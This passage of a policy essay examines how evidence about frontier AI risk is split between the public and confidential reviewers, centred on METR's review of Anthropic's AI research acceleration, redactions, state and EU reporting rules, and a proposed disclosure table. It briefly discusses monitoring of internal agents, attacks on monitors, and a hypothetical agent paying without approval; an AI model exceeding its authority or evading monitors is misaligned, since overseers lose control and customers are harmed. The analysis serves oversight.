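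In May 2026, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the main pieces of evidence was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR said provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR could publish this disagreement but could not make Anthropic withdraw the conclusion. METR also noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, and that it had not judged whether withholding this evidence was appropriate. Even a critical review can therefore leave that question unanswered, though it is the most useful one for outsiders.

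Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, with a summary for everyone else. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, with power to withdraw accreditation. That body would not discipline bad companies, but the travel company's contract could do so by setting disclosure deadlines in advance. If the auditor found that the agent sometimes paid without approval, the auditor would have to tell the board within a day and publish the finding after 30 days, whether or not the company had fixed the fault.

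Charnock and colleagues note that confidentiality reduces the risk to a company's reputation and so encourages more open reviews. They also say it can't stop a regulator from being unimpressed, which is appropriate. But confidentiality also lets a company ignore a critical review without its customers knowing.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most useful test so far of what confidential review can achieve. It concerned the speed of AI research, not the safety of any customer's agent. Still, a review of an agent's failures would involve much the same terms of access and arguments over redaction.

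From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency, computing power used, spending on agents, staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI did by itself. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

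METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explains that a marked acceleration would have been surprising before the review, and that most of its staff on the project accepted it after seeing the internal evidence. Access therefore changed the reviewers' minds in a direction that many people found alarming, which is some evidence that they weren't simply repeating the company's public statements.

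METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether the findings depended on them. METR did all three and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

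Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on new models, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The racing objection is most persuasive here because the evidence concerned how to build powerful models more quickly.

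METR also examined the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

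August's "not yet twice" and November's "about twice" measure different things, so comparing them is not enough to establish this finding. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would have been without AI, in a report covering the period up to 15 July. METR was comparing the growth of models' abilities in October with earlier growth. METR's criticism has stronger support than that comparison because it rests on the private version and other internal data. Anthropic's redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates could be, so readers know which way the August report erred but not by how much. Nothing METR published shows that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone.

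Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. No outsider could have established from public documents alone that the August report was too reassuring, so publication without review had failed its readers. But the review would have been much less useful without publication. The public would still have the August version if METR had reported only to Anthropic's board, and METR would have had no public statement to correct if Anthropic had not published one.

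The redactions show the main weakness of confidential review. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own team disagreed internally, and that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. When experts interpret evidence differently, it helps to have more of them review it. Anthropic's argument about a road map justifies hiding the causes of the speed-up from other developers, but not obviously from a second team of reviewers under the same confidentiality rules. A second team would have let readers rely on two judgements instead of one. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, passed on the suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

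### What laws and agreements require

Three sets of rules for developers of advanced models already set out which evidence goes to the public and which goes to officials. The table is based on Charnock and colleagues' account of these rules, which focuses on models that companies use internally.

| Rules | What the public receives | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework explaining how the developer handles catastrophic risk, including from internal use, and a transparency report with each new model | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
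| New York's RAISE Act | A framework that also covers internal use | Confidential quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | No specified details about internal use | Reports on each model, including how the developer has used it and expects to use it, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, New York's to its Department of Financial Services and Europe's to the EU AI Office. In each case, the public sees general policies, while officials receive more specific information about risks and incidents. California's SB 53 does not directly require an outside evaluation, so the officials who receive a summary may have no independent way to check it.

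Charnock and colleagues think developers have weak incentives to mislead in these reports, because SB 53's published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim turns out to be false. That seems optimistic, because the record increases the penalty for being caught but does little to make getting caught more likely. A false claim about events inside a company's network can go undetected for a long time unless a reviewer or an employee contradicts it.

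The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies more on auditors. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes its commitments as voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors can start work without these standards, but the six companies' audits will be easier to compare if they all apply the same ones. The deadline also sets no required depth for an audit. An AAL-1 review of a single product and an AAL-2 review of the whole company would both involve an outside auditor.

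The least transparent arrangement is the US government's own testing of models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before launch. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. There are good reasons to keep the government's hacking tests secret, but it is much harder to see why the terms should be secret too, such as which models the government tests, what counts as failure and whether anyone can delay a launch. Without knowing the terms, a customer can't tell whether a released model passed a test, drew no government objection in time, or was never tested.

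These arrangements cover the companies that build the most advanced models. Most businesses that deploy agents will be connected to them only through the contract with their supplier, and none of the arrangements requires the travel company to publish its wrong bookings.

### Which evidence should go to whom

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed starting point for dividing evidence by audience. They list questions that developers should answer about models doing "privileged" work inside the company, such as writing training code, testing other models and maintaining infrastructure. They organise the questions by subject and discuss which answers could be public, but for now they let developers decide exactly where to draw the line between public and confidential answers.

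| Subject | What could be public | What reviewers and regulators should see |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on standard tests, and how internal models relate to public ones, after a short delay | Detailed allocation of computing power |
| Use | The general kinds of task the models do | The specific training pipelines they work on, and how independently |
| Safeguards | General training methods, and a broad account of monitoring | The design of monitors, and security-critical results of attempts to defeat them |
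| Governance | Summaries of rules for staff, prohibited uses and ways to report concerns | Who can use which model, and details of audits |

They recommend new reports every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of models changes significantly. If a company will answer only a few questions, they would first ask which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training pipelines a human expert reviews.

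Their boundary is sometimes too cautious. They would reserve details of models' autonomy for trusted reviewers, but Anthropic has published quite a lot about it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. These figures reveal no obvious secrets, but they also don't show how many harmful decisions the monitor missed. A confidential attack on the monitor, like METR's three-week exercise, can provide evidence of that.

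The division below seems reasonable for an agent that customers use, such as the travel agent. Under this division, a company publishes unless it has a specific reason not to.

| Evidence | Audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test failures, attack success rates and numbers of trials, with and without guardrails | Public, at launch | Customers need them to compare agents, and they reveal no method of attack. |
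| How the company uses customers' data in training | Public, before it collects the data | Nobody can refuse a use they learn about afterwards. |
| Monitoring coverage, detection rates, false alarms and response times | Public, every quarter | They identify no traveller, and a count of incidents means little without them. |
| A serious incident | Public at once in outline, with the details after the investigation | Victims need to act early, and early details are often wrong. |
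| A flaw that attackers could use | Reviewers at once, and the public in summary after the fix or a fixed deadline | Delay protects customers, and the deadline stops it becoming permanent. |
| How much the developer's internal agents do without supervision | Public in summary, with details for reviewers | The total shows the scale of the risk, while the details may reveal how the developer works. |
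| Working attacks, live test items and the exact rules of a monitor | Reviewers only | Publication would make each of them less useful, or dangerous. |
| Raw logs and a model's raw reasoning | Reviewers only, after removing personal data where possible | They can contain private information, and rivals can train on the reasoning. |
| The methods that speed up a developer's research | Reviewers and regulators only | Publication could make other developers go faster. |
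| What the company has withheld, why, and who has seen it | Public, always | Readers can't otherwise judge how complete the evidence is. |

The detection rate is the most debatable item in the public rows. Knowing that the monitors miss half of the incidents in the activity they cover would help an employee or outside attacker who plans to misuse the travel company's agent. A security team might reasonably publish a range, or wait until it has improved the monitors. But if the company withholds the rate indefinitely, customers who know only that it confirmed 40 incidents while monitoring a fifth of all activity will estimate a total of 200, when the true number is nearer 400.

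People who favour openness could object more fundamentally that the reviewer-only rows contain the evidence that matters most. Almost anything damaging also has some commercial value or could help some attacker, so a company can move it into those rows by choosing the right label. The Anthropic case supports this objection, because the redactions covered most of what had persuaded METR. Three conditions would limit this problem. An outsider should judge each label, as METR did with the five redactions in March. The company should have to justify each secret again on a set date. And the reviewer should always be free to say that its conclusion depends on something the public can't see.

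Someone worried about racing would object instead that even METR's headline figure told competitors too much. Competitors who learn that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before may try to keep up, even if they don't know how Anthropic does it. That risk is real, but the figure also gave officials and the public their first independent estimate of how quickly the danger might be growing. They could hardly have debated whether to slow the research down without some idea of its speed.
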